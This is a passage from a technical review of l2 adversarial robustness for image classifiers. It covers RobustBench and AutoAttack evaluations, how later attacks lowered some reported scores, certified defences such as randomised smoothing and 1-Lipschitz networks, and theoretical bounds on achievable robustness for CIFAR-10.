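The other two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network assign the image to a chosen wrong class, and it succeeds if that perturbation fits inside the ball. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can still succeed where a network's gradients are misleading. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake.

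A small demonstration in the RobustBench documentation shows the sequence on 50 test images, under l-infinity attacks at radius 8/255. The network classifies 46 of them correctly without an attack. PGD on the cross-entropy breaks 19 of those, and the search with the logit ratio breaks one of the remaining 27, which leaves 26 images, or 52% of the 50. A plain PGD attack on the same images left 29, or 58%, so the first half of AutoAttack broke three more.

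### Which networks RobustBench accepts

Classifiers can fool a fixed set of attacks, so Croce and colleagues restrict what researchers may submit. They exclude classifiers whose gradient with respect to the pixels is generally zero, such as a network that rounds every pixel to a few coarse levels. A very small change to the image doesn't change the rounded version, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. But a larger change within the l2 ball may push several pixels over a rounding threshold and change the predicted label.

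They also exclude classifiers that use random numbers when they classify. These may give different answers for the same image, which changes what robust accuracy means, and the randomness makes the gradients noisy. Finally, they exclude classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering, because getting gradients through that process takes a great deal of computation or is impossible. In their experience, defences that break these rules mostly obstruct gradient-based attacks and add little robustness, unless they come with a proof.

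The organisers run AutoAttack on each submission themselves instead of copying the score from the paper. For almost all networks, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original publication reported. AutoAttack also flags its result when it looks unreliable. Anyone may then submit a better attack, perhaps one designed for that network, and the leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved.

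### Scores that later attacks lowered

A new attack can only lower a network's listed score. The clearest l2 example of a lowered score is *MeanSparse* (2024), a method for modifying a network after adversarial training. It adds operators next to the network's activation functions to suppress small variations of each internal feature around its mean, on the idea that these variations contribute little to correct classification but help the attacker considerably. The method raised the network with 84.97% to 87.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a new l2 record by more than two points. However, the RobustBench software lists the modified network at 84.33%, below the original.

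The l2 list gives only the final score, not the attack that produced it. For the l-infinity versions, RobustBench names the attack as AutoAttack's PGD combined with backward pass differentiable approximation. An operator that maps a range of values to their mean has zero gradient over that range, so an ordinary gradient attack loses part of its signal. The approximation runs the real network forwards but replaces this operator with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. The l2 score very probably fell for the same reason.

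| Dataset and threat model | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack only | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 radius 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

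In every row, the method appears to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack but lowers it under the attack that gets around the flat operators. The drop is two points in the third row and slight in the others. CIFAR-100, in the last row, is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

The l-infinity table contains a larger correction, for a network with a component that solves a differential equation. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 71.28%. The network builds on an existing robust network, and perturbations computed on that simpler network lowered the new one's accuracy to 64.20%. The simpler network's own robust accuracy is 66.56%. Here too, the added component had made the network harder to attack directly without making it more robust.

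Conventional networks have held up much better. Several l-infinity entries on RobustBench were also tested by their own authors with another attack, MultiTargeted, which lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points, from 58.63% to 58.50%. The l2 record holder is a conventional network, so its 84.97% is unlikely to be wrong by several points, although a new attack could still lower it.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2019

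The earliest entry in the l2 table is a network from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a 2019 conference paper. A ResNet-50 released with the *Robustness* software library followed in September of that year. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* and *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* followed in 2020. The last of these, from October, introduced the large WideResNet-70-16 to the table. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* used the same network in March 2021. The table below gives the main steps, with scores from the list of 22 May 2026.

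| Date | Work | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Decoupling Direction and Norm | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 89.05% | 66.44% |
| Sep 2019 | Robustness library | ResNet-50 | none | 90.83% | 69.24% |
| 2020 | Adversarial Weight Perturbation | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 88.51% | 73.66% |
| 2020 | In- and Out-Distribution | WideResNet-34-10 | from outside CIFAR-10 | 93.96% | 78.79% |
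| Oct 2020 | Uncovering the Limits | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| Oct 2020 | Uncovering the Limits | WideResNet-70-16 | from outside CIFAR-10 | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| Mar 2021 | Fixing Data Augmentation | WideResNet-70-16 | synthetic | 92.41% | 80.42% |
| Mar 2021 | Fixing Data Augmentation | WideResNet-70-16 | from outside CIFAR-10 | 95.74% | 82.32% |
| Feb 2023 | Better Diffusion Models | WideResNet-70-16 | synthetic, 50 million | 95.54% | 84.97% |
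| Jun 2024 | MeanSparse | WideResNet-70-16, modified | as in the row above | 95.51% | 84.33% |

An ordinary network without adversarial training, which the list includes for comparison, has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports 84.86% for its best l2 network, 0.11 points (eleven of the 10,000 test images) below the leaderboard's figure. The paper uses a slightly larger radius than the leaderboard, 128/255, and the choice of random starting points can also shift a score by a few images. The paper reports an improvement of 4.44 points over the previous state of the art, by which it means the 80.42% of March 2021, the best earlier result without photographs from outside CIFAR-10. The improvement over the best earlier result of any kind, 82.32%, is 2.54 points.

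The leaderboard does not count synthetic images as extra data if the generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. A cross in its column for extra data can therefore mean 50,000 training images or tens of millions. The two results from October 2020 show how much the added images matter: with the same type of network, they came with a difference of six points in robust accuracy. (Why more images help is a question for the section on training data.)

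Improvement slowed quickly. The record below starts with the *Robustness* library's network and gives the best score of any kind at each date.

| Period | Record at start and end | Gain per year | Images that fail under attack, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2019 to Oct 2020 | 69.24% to 80.53% | 10.4 points | 19.5% |
| Oct 2020 to Mar 2021 | 80.53% to 82.32% | 4.3 points | 17.7% |
| Mar 2021 to Feb 2023 | 82.32% to 84.97% | 1.4 points | 15.0% |
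| Feb 2023 to May 2026 | 84.97%, unchanged | 0 | 15.0% |

Gains in percentage points have to shrink as a score approaches 100%, so the share of remaining failures removed in each period is a fairer measure. By that measure, progress has also slowed. Failures fell by 37% in the thirteen months to October 2020, by 15% in the twenty-three months to February 2023, and not at all since then.

Progress slowed later for networks trained without extra photographs. Their best score rose from 74.50% to 80.42% in the five months to March 2021, when synthetic images came into use. It then rose by 2.4 points a year until February 2023.

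The plateau in the l2 record after 2023 is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks, because few people have tried to beat the record. The l2 list for CIFAR-10 contains 20 defended networks, against 75 in the l-infinity list. Bartoldson and colleagues set the current l-infinity record at radius 8/255 in 2024, reaching 73.71% with 300 million synthetic images. That was 2.64 points above the best network of the year before. Nobody has submitted an l2 network trained at that scale. The same recipe under l2 attacks might well raise the l2 record by a point or two, but it would need far more computation.

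The record network fails on 1,503 of the 10,000 test images under attack. It misclassifies 446 of these even without an attack, and the attack causes the other 1,057 errors, about 70% of the total. The ResNet-50 of September 2019 misclassified 917 images without an attack and another 2,159 under attack, so both kinds of failure have roughly halved. If the record network kept all its correct clean answers under attack, its robust accuracy would be 95.54%.

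Network size accounts for part of the spread in the list. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 reaches 83.68% with the recipe of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, only 1.29 points below the record network. The synthetic-data recipe of March 2021 reaches 75.86% with an 18-layer network, 78.80% with WideResNet-28-10 and 80.42% with WideResNet-70-16.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

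Comparable l2 figures are scarce for other datasets. The RobustBench paper also sets an l2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-100, but the software's CIFAR-100 tables cover only l-infinity attacks and common corruptions such as fog and blur.

The l-infinity results give a rough idea of how much harder CIFAR-100 is than CIFAR-10. At l-infinity radius 8/255, the recipe behind the l2 record reaches 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy falls from 93.25% to 75.22%. These numbers don't support a reliable estimate of l2 robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. But robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so if clean accuracy is similar under l2 training, this recipe cannot get close to 85% on CIFAR-100.

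On ImageNet, the ranked networks again face l-infinity attacks, at radius 4/255. The l2 figures come from individual papers that use different radii. For example, Engstrom and colleagues report 35.16% at radius 3, and Croce and Hein report roughly 41% at radius 2. Both figures are for ResNet-50, a modest network by current standards. In the l-infinity ranking, ResNet-50 networks reach at most 34.96%, while the best entry, a far larger network, reaches 59.68%, which suggests that the choice of network matters a lot. Without an equivalent l2 ranking, we can't tell how close the published l2 figures are to what the best current networks could reach.

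### Randomised smoothing

Attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Researchers mainly use two methods to prove lower bounds under the l2 norm. One is randomised smoothing, which leaves the network unchanged. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of an image, uses the network to classify the result, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most frequent label. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the underlying network.

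Let $p_1$ be the probability of the most frequent label under the noise and $p_2$ that of the runner-up. Prach and Lampert give the radius within which no perturbation can change the smoothed label:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ means that a standard Gaussian variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

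The formula comes from a worst-case argument. An attacker who shifts the image by a distance $r$ also shifts the centre of the noise by $r$. The shifted noise overlaps heavily with the original noise, so the label probabilities cannot change much. Among all networks that give the top label probability $p_1$ before the shift, that probability falls most for a network with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift, where it drops to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-r/\sigma)$. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_2)+r/\sigma)$. Setting the two equal and solving for $r$ gives the formula. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, the certified radius is 0.32, and at that distance both labels could have probability one half.

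More noise gives a larger certified radius for the same probabilities but makes the image harder to recognise. Prach and Lampert use $\sigma=1/8$. If the runner-up takes all the remaining probability, the top label needs a probability of 0.87 to certify a radius of 36/255 at this noise level, and 0.99997 to certify a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma=0.5$, a probability of 0.84 would be enough for a radius of 0.5, but the network would have to recognise images that are mostly noise. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise has a typical l2 length of about 7 with $\sigma=1/8$ and about 28 with $\sigma=0.5$. The network therefore has to tolerate random perturbations many times longer than the adversarial ones it must withstand, which is feasible only because random noise does much less harm per unit of length.

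Nobody can compute $p_1$ and $p_2$ exactly for a deep network, so the guarantee is statistical. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image all receive the same label, then $p_1$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 0.31 at $\sigma=1/8$. To certify a radius of 0.5 at the same noise level and confidence, about 218,000 copies would all have to receive the same label. Prach and Lampert note that smoothing usually takes several thousand predictions per image. Their experiments use 1,000 copies and put the observed frequencies straight into the formula, so the results estimate the smoothed classifier's robustness but do not strictly prove it.

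The random noise also keeps smoothed classifiers out of the main RobustBench rankings. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and yield certificates, but their standard attacks do not measure that robustness reliably.

### 1-Lipschitz networks

The other method builds the guarantee into the network by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that no layer increases the distance between two inputs. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz too, so a perturbation of length 0.5 can move the list of class scores by at most 0.5.

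Designers have to choose each component with this in mind. Prach and Lampert use linear layers that rescale their weights so that they cannot lengthen any vector. Their activation function, MaxMin, takes values in pairs and puts the larger one first. This keeps both values and cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The network reduces the image's resolution by rearranging pixels into more channels instead of averaging them.

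The margin rule then applies with $L=1$, so the correct class's score must exceed every other class's by more than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. The factor $\sqrt2$ comes from the worst case, where the perturbation lowers the correct score by $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ and raises another by the same amount, which moves the scores by an l2 distance of exactly $\varepsilon$. Checking this margin takes one run of the network, and the guarantee is deterministic. This is why Prach and Lampert call 1-Lipschitz networks the most practical current method for learning with guarantees.

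Large margins are hard to obtain because a 1-Lipschitz network, unlike an ordinary one, cannot increase them by scaling up its weights. Prach and Lampert therefore train with a loss that subtracts an offset of 0.25 from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. The correct class then has to outscore every other class by more than 0.25 for the loss to count the prediction as correct. This offset is slightly more than the margin of 0.20 needed for a certificate at radius 36/255, but far less than the 0.71 needed at radius 0.5.

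Progress in this line of work has also been slow. Prach and Lampert cite a large comparison of 1-Lipschitz networks in which designs that used very different amounts of memory and computation reached quite similar robust accuracy.

### How attacks and proofs bracket the true value

In its l-infinity table at radius 8/255, RobustBench includes a five-layer network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020) with 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network's true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are only 0.4 points apart. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

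The l2 record has no such interval because RobustBench lists no certificate for the network that holds it. Certified results that stop below radius 0.5, such as those for other networks in *LipNeXt*, do not show what accuracy a classifier can achieve at that radius.

The usual radius of 36/255 is even further from 0.5. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 70% at 36/255. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 could be anywhere from zero to 70%, depending on how many of its margins exceed 0.71 rather than just 0.20. Anyone with the network could count the margins above 0.71 in a single pass over the test set, so the comparison is missing mostly because of which radii researchers choose to report. Randomised smoothing allows the same check if the noise level and the number of copies are large enough for a radius of 0.5.

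## How much l2 robustness does theory allow?

The record network misclassifies 15% of CIFAR-10 test images under l2 attacks of radius 0.5. Theorists have used "could" in three senses when asking whether any classifier could do much better, and the answer depends on the sense.

The weakest claim is that a robust classifier exists for a particular set of images, such as the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The classifier can be any rule, even one that stores each image with its label. A stronger claim is that a robust classifier exists for the whole distribution, meaning all the photographs that might have ended up in the dataset. A distribution's optimal robust loss is the lowest error under attack that any classifier can reach on it. The strongest claim is that some training procedure can find a classifier that is robust on the whole distribution from $n$ examples.

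The weakest claim implies little about accuracy on new images. Suppose we replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. If all the images are more than 1.0 apart, the balls of radius 0.5 around them don't overlap. A classifier could then give every point in a ball the label of the image at its centre, and its robust accuracy on the training images would be 100%. But on new images with equally random labels, no classifier's expected accuracy could exceed 10%, even without an attack.

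### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two points from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Let $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ be the set of all possible images in class $i$. The proof gives each class a score, which is the distance from the image to that set divided by $r$:

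$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big).$$

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. An unperturbed image of class $y$ belongs to $\mathcal X^{(y)}$, so its score for $y$ is 0, while its score for every other class is at least 2. Moving the image by a distance of at most $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, and therefore each score by at most 1. The score for $y$ is then at most 1, and the others are still at least 1. (A tie is possible only if two classes are exactly $2r$ apart.)

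For example, suppose $r=0.5$ and a photograph of a cat is 1.2 away from the nearest possible image of any other class. After a perturbation of length 0.5, the photograph is at most 0.5 from the set of cats and at least 0.7 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

The scores are locally Lipschitz with constant $1/r$, so they change gradually around the data. The theorem holds for any distance, including l2, and covers the whole distribution as long as all of it is separated. But the construction needs the complete sets $\mathcal X^{(i)}$, which nobody has. If we use the training images instead, the guarantee covers only those images. A new photograph of a cat is at distance zero from the set of all possible cat images, but it may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat.

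Yang and colleagues measured separation only in the l-infinity norm. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.212 apart. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220. The theorem therefore guarantees that a robust classifier exists for the training images up to an l-infinity radius of 0.106, more than three times the usual 8/255.

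The same measurement gives only a weak guarantee for l2. The l2 distance between two images is never smaller than their largest difference in any single value, so images that are 0.212 apart in l-infinity are at least 0.212 apart in l2. This guarantees a radius of 0.106, only about a fifth of the benchmark's 0.5. The guarantee is weak because it must hold even when two images differ in a single value. If just 23 of the 3,072 values differ by 0.212, the l2 distance exceeds 1.0, which is enough for radius 0.5.

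Direct l2 measurements give much larger distances. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computed the distance from each CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour in another class. The class averages range from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks. These averages do not rule out a few very close pairs.

Even one pair of nearly identical images with different labels can make the separation theorem useless. Yang and colleagues found an image that appears twice with different labels in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. This makes the dataset's separation zero, although a classifier only has to get one of the two copies wrong. A more useful calculation would count the errors that such pairs make unavoidable.

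### Counting the conflicts between two classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, solved this problem for two classes. Two images from different classes conflict if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. An attacker can move either image to the midpoint between them, where the classifier can give only one answer, so no classifier can get both right under attack.

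The minimum number of errors can be smaller than the number of conflicts. Suppose there are three cats, A, B and C, and three dogs, 1, 2 and 3. Cat A conflicts with all three dogs, and cat B conflicts with dog 1. A classifier can get cat A and dog 1 wrong and be robustly correct on the other four images, so two errors are enough to resolve all four conflicts. Fewer than two is impossible, because A–2 and B–1 are conflicting pairs with no image in common, and each pair forces at least one error.

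In general, let $M$ be the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no image. With $k$ images in each class, the lowest possible error under attack is

$$\frac{M}{2k},$$

or 2/6 in the example. König's theorem, a classical result about graphs with two groups of vertices, ensures that sacrificing $M$ well-chosen images always removes every conflict. The bound is therefore exact.

Optimal transport extends the idea from lists of images to probability distributions. It moves the probability of one class onto the other while keeping the fraction moved between non-conflicting images as small as possible. If that smallest fraction is $C$, the lowest possible error for two equally common classes is $(1-C)/2$. The error can be zero if the classes are so far apart that no images conflict ($C=1$), but the best classifier can only guess if every image can be paired with a conflicting one ($C=0$).

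This theorem applies to a whole distribution, but using it requires knowing that distribution. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also derives bounds from the geometry of the classes in high dimensions. For photographs, Bhagoji and colleagues used a sample, so their results apply only to the sampled images.

One study computed the lowest achievable error under l2 attacks for 2,000 training images each from two CIFAR-10 classes, cats and horses. An adversarially trained ResNet-18, attacked with PGD on the same images, had a higher error, and the difference grew with the radius. Beyond a radius of 1.5, training no longer converged. Since PGD can miss adversarial examples, the true difference may be larger.

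### More than two classes

With three or more classes, considering only pairs of images is no longer enough. Dai and colleagues therefore use a conflict hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two nodes. Each node is a training image, and a link, or hyperedge, joins a set of images from different classes if their balls all share a point.

Their classifier may give probabilities instead of a single answer. The loss on an image is one minus the lowest probability the classifier gives to the correct label anywhere in the ball. For a classifier that always gives a single answer, the average loss is the share of images that it misclassifies somewhere in the ball.

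Let $q_v$ be the probability of the correct label that the classifier maintains throughout the ball around image $v$. If several images share a point, their labels have to share the available probability there, so their values of $q$ can't add up to more than 1. With $p_v$ for the weight of each image in the dataset, the optimal loss $L^*$ follows from a linear program:

$$1-L^*=\max_q\sum_v p_vq_v,\qquad q_v\ge0,\qquad \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

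A single image counts as a hyperedge too, which keeps every $q_v$ at or below 1.

Any solution of the program corresponds to a real classifier. At each point in the space, this classifier gives each class the largest $q_v$ among the images of that class whose balls contain the point. Because these balls share a point, the constraints keep the total at or below 1, and any remaining probability can go to any class. The program's optimum is therefore the lowest loss that any classifier can achieve on the sample.

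Dai and colleagues illustrate the role of hyperedges with three images from three different classes. Suppose the images form an equilateral triangle with sides of 0.95 and the attacker's radius is 0.5. Each pair conflicts, since the midpoint is 0.475 from both images. But the centre of the triangle is about 0.55 from each corner, so no point lies in all three balls. The constraints are

$$q_u+q_v\le1,\qquad q_u+q_w\le1,\qquad q_v+q_w\le1.$$

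Adding them shows that $q_u+q_v+q_w$ can't exceed 1.5. If the images have equal weight, the best average and the optimal loss are therefore both 1/2. A classifier achieves this by giving probability 1/2 to each of the two possible classes wherever two balls overlap. The attacker can hold the classifier to this value by moving each image to one of its two shared midpoints at random, which makes two classes equally likely at every midpoint.

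A classifier that must give a single answer can be robustly correct on only one of the three images, so its loss is 2/3. If the triangle's sides are shorter than about 0.87, all three balls share a point and the constraint becomes $q_u+q_v+q_w\le1$. The optimal loss is then 2/3 for every kind of classifier.

The weights matter as well. If one image has weight 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the best strategy is to answer with the heavy image's class everywhere, for a loss of 0.4. (Dai and colleagues' general formulas for this example give the accuracy, here 0.6, but label it as the loss.)

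### What the calculations give for CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues solved the three-class problem for l2 attacks on CIFAR-10 planes, birds and ships, using 1,000 training images per class. They also trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the same three classes with TRADES for 100 epochs and attacked it with AutoAttack's version of PGD. At a radius where the optimal loss is near 0, the network's loss was not much better than 0.6, while guessing among three classes gives 0.67.

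A loss so close to that of guessing suggests that training largely failed. Larger networks helped only at radius 1, the smallest radius in that comparison. Dai and colleagues also tried training without the images on which even the optimal classifier must lose some accuracy, but at radius 3 this raised the loss on the full training set from 0.57 to 0.64. Even radius 1 is twice the benchmark's, so these tests don't show how well networks fit their training images at radius 0.5.

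For all ten classes and the full training set, the exact program is too large because it would need every hyperedge of up to ten images. Dai and colleagues instead find lower and upper bounds on the loss. Leaving out the larger hyperedges gives the classifier fewer constraints to satisfy, so the resulting loss is a lower bound. For the upper bound, they show that a sufficiently large set of images without any conflicts must exist, and a classifier can be robustly correct on all of those images at once.

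At small radii the two bounds nearly coincide, and the upper bound becomes loose only from a radius of about 4.5. At radius 3, adding constraints from about 3 million hyperedges of three images and 10 million of four left the lower bound unchanged. Pairwise conflicts are thus enough for a good estimate, and using them alone is much faster. At radius 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and nearly three hours with triples, and it hadn't finished after a day with sets of four.

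The conflicts are also unevenly spread across classes. At radius 4, most pairs of CIFAR-10 classes still have low optimal losses when considered on their own. Birds and deer have the highest loss, followed by frogs paired with either of them. These three classes also have the shortest average distances to their nearest neighbours in other classes.

Dai and colleagues give an optimal loss of 0 for CIFAR-10 at radii of 1.0 and 2.0. The best certified networks on the leaderboard they consulted had losses of 0.6 and 0.8 at those radii, or certified accuracies of 40% and 20%. Part of this difference arises because a certificate can understate a network's robustness, and because leaderboard scores are normally computed on test images, whereas the optimum is for the training images.

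The zeros may also be rounded. The same passage gives an optimal loss of 0 at radius 2.0 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but a table in the paper's supplement lists 0.0045 for just three of the digits. An error of that size would be small compared with the record network's 15% at radius 0.5. Close pairs of training images with different labels therefore do not explain why adversarial training fails to fit CIFAR-10 at the benchmark radius.

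### Why a sample can look easier than its distribution

The conflict calculations are bounds for a finite set of images, and the optimal loss tends to rise as the set grows. Dai and colleagues computed it for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 with different sets of images:

| l2 radius | 1,000 training images per digit | Full training set | Test set, about 1,000 per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
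| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% | 1.49% |
| 3.0 | 8.77% | 10.98% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% | 21.81% |

Adding images to a sample can create conflicts but can't remove any. More generally, the optimal robust loss on a random sample is, on average, no higher than the optimal robust loss on the whole distribution. The best classifier for the distribution has, on average, the same robust loss on a random sample as on the distribution, and the best classifier for that particular sample does at least as well on it, and usually better.

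How much lower it is depends on the data, and a simple Gaussian model shows that the difference can be extreme. Suppose there are two equally common classes, with images scattered around the means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The best possible robust accuracy under l2 attacks of radius $\varepsilon\le\|\mu\|_2$ follows from a theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues:

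$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

As before, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

One half of the proof uses the classifier that labels $x$ by the sign of $\mu\cdot x$. Its decision boundary is a flat surface halfway between the means. The distance from an image to the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side, is Gaussian with mean $\|\mu\|_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The image is robustly correct if this distance is more than $\varepsilon$, which happens with exactly the probability in the formula.

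The other half of the argument uses an attacker who shifts every image by $\varepsilon$ directly towards the opposite mean. This produces two Gaussian classes whose means are only $\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon$ from the midpoint. The best classifier for these shifted classes is no more accurate than the formula allows. The classifier's guaranteed accuracy therefore equals the limit this attack imposes, so neither the classifier nor the attacker can do better.

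With $\|\mu\|_2=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the best clean accuracy is $\Phi(2)\approx97.7\%$. The best robust accuracy is $\Phi(1.5)\approx93.3\%$ at radius 0.5, 84.1% at radius 1, and 50%, the level of guessing, at radius 2. More data or computing power cannot raise these limits, because the classes overlap.

Now suppose these Gaussian "images" have 3,072 values, like those in CIFAR-10. Two random images from opposite classes are then about 78 apart, give or take about 1. In a sample of 50,000 images, almost certainly no two would be within 1.0 of each other. The conflict calculation at radius 0.5 would therefore give an optimal loss of zero, even though every classifier has an error of at least 6.7% on the distribution.

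CIFAR-10's classes may overlap much less than the two Gaussian clouds in the example. But the example shows that the absence of conflicts among 50,000 images is no evidence that the distribution permits perfect robustness. Yang and colleagues similarly caution that they must assume the available images represent the distribution well before they can conclude from their separation measurements that a robust classifier exists for it.

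Learning the classifier from data is harder still. For the Gaussian model, Bhagoji and colleagues also calculate the lowest error any learning rule can reach when it has to estimate $\mu$ from $n$ examples (discussed in the section on training data).

### The argument from concentration of measure

Some theorists have argued that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable. They start from the errors that almost every classifier makes on unperturbed images. In some high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds a noticeable share of the probability, say 1%, lies close to nearly all the rest, a property called concentration of measure. If a classifier's errors fill such a region, an attacker can push almost any image into it with a small perturbation.

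Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, trace the argument to *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which proved such a result for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extended it to every concentrated distribution. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* also cites *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2019) among papers that reach such conclusions under assumptions about the data.

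The general theorem uses the concentration function $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$. If a region contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the distribution, $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$ is the smallest share it can contain after being enlarged by $\varepsilon$ in all directions. A classifier with clean error $\alpha$ must have an error under attack of at least $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$.

For a standard Gaussian distribution and l2 distance, the function is known exactly:

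$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\varepsilon\big).$$

A classifier with a clean error of 5% has an error under attack of at least 12.6% at radius 0.5 and at least 91% at radius 3. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical point of this distribution has length about 55, so a perturbation about a twentieth as long is enough to make any such classifier misclassify most points, however it was trained.

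The argument requires a clean error above zero, so it sets no limit for a perfect classifier. It also assumes that every possible image has one true label, and it counts an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the perturbed image. The usual definition compares the answer with the label of the original image. The two definitions agree as long as no allowed perturbation changes the true label.

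Above all, the data have to be concentrated at the radius in question. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends the Gaussian formula to data that vary more in some directions than in others. For l2, the extended formula divides the attacker's radius by the largest standard deviation in any direction. Photographs vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness. If the largest standard deviation were 5, a radius of 0.5 would shrink to 0.1, and a 5% error would have to grow only to 6.1%.

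### Measuring concentration on real images

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested whether CIFAR-10 is concentrated enough for the argument to matter. They looked for a region that contained about 5% of the images and gained as few as possible when enlarged. They built the region from balls centred on training images, adding at each step the ball that did best after enlargement. They counted the test images inside the region before and after enlarging it. For comparison, they used the method of *Adversarial Spheres*, which cuts off part of the space with a flat surface.

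| l2 radius | Region made of balls | Region behind a flat surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2453 | 5.16% grows to 5.53% | 5.27% grows to 5.58% |
| 0.4905 | 5.14% grows to 5.83% | 5.27% grows to 5.93% |
| 0.9810 | 5.12% grows to 6.56% | 5.27% grows to 6.47% |

If a classifier's errors filled the region made of balls, an attack with a radius of almost 0.5 would raise its error from 5.14% to 5.83%. The record network's error rises from 4.46% to 15.03%. Concentration can therefore account for less than one of the roughly ten percentage points that the attack adds. A better search could only find regions that grow less, so, apart from sampling error, the table overstates the effect of concentration.

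The l-infinity results show how much the search method can matter. At radius 8/255, the best region that Mahloujifar and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 grew from 5.94% to 18.13%, suggesting a serious limit. Prescott and colleagues searched among regions bounded by a flat surface, using the directions in which the images vary most, and found one that grew only from 5.22% to 6.28%. They concluded that concentration isn't an important cause of current classifiers' vulnerability on these benchmarks. Their image experiments covered only l-infinity, but the l2 figures in the table suggest the same.

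These results remove one reason to think l2 robustness of 94% is impossible, but they do not prove it is achievable. The hypothetical classifier gives the true label everywhere outside its error region, so constructing it would require already knowing the true labels. Mahloujifar and colleagues and Prescott and colleagues both leave open whether any training procedure could find such a classifier.

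Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that such a classifier would make very strange mistakes. Their example is again a pair of Gaussian classes under l2 attacks, but now a point's true label depends on which side of the boundary it lies. The region that grows least is far out on one side, beyond the mean of one class. A classifier with errors only there would fail on the easiest inputs and get all the ambiguous ones right, whereas real classifiers tend to do the opposite.

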